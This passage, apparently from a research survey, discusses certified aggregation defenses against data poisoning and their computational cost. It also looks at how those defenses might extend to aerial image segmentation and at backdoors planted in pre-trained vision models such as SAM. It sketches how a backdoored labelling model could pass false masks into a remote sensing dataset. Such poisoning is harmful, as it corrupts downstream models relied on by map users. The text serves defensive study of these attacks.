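where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the rival and 0 otherwise. With seven votes against two, the guarantee covers two changes. Altering an image counts as two, because the altered version may land in a different group from the original. As Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, explain, the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool networks that trained on clean data.

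Such methods are usually criticised for the computation and data they need. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), they can require thousands of networks and thousands of times more data than a single classifier. Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by making each network narrower. On 1.28 million small photographs, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network, but classifying 50,000 images took about six to eight times as long. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) strengthened the guarantee by letting the groups overlap, which raised the share of traffic-sign test images with a guarantee by up to 4.77 percentage points.

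All these tests concern classification, and nobody appears to have published such a guarantee for segmentation. The vote would be easy to adapt, since the networks could vote on each pixel. The defender would have to divide the data by original image, because one poisoned image can supply many training squares. Grouping images by location would also keep an altered image in its original group, so it would affect only one vote.

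The small size of aerial datasets is a bigger obstacle. UAVid has 210 training images, so a poisoning rate of 10% means 21 altered images, possibly in 21 different groups. Only a unanimous vote of at least 43 networks could withstand that, and each network would train on about five images.

### Pre-trained models

A victim who downloads a network instead of training one can't divide the data. Gu and colleagues examined this case with Swedish traffic signs and found that a backdoor partly survived retraining for a new task. The same could happen when a victim adapts a downloaded Earth-observation model, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Islam and colleagues tested a backdoor inherited this way.

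The closest evidence comes from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pre-trained network that outlines whatever object a user points to. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in a small version of SAM 2. The backdoors made the model distort an object's outline, erase it or draw one where there was no object. The attack success rate was about 91% for each, but the images showed laboratory glassware rather than aerial scenes.

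A backdoored SAM could corrupt the data used to train map-making models. The masks in SAMRS, a remote sensing dataset, were produced with the help of SAM. If an attacker tampered with the SAM used to label such a dataset, images containing the trigger could receive false masks, and models trained on the dataset might inherit the backdoor.

No new backdoor attack on aerial segmentation appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *ConSeg* and Zhang and colleagues used ordinary photographs. *OOBA* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used remote sensing images but attacked object detection, which locates objects without labelling every pixel.
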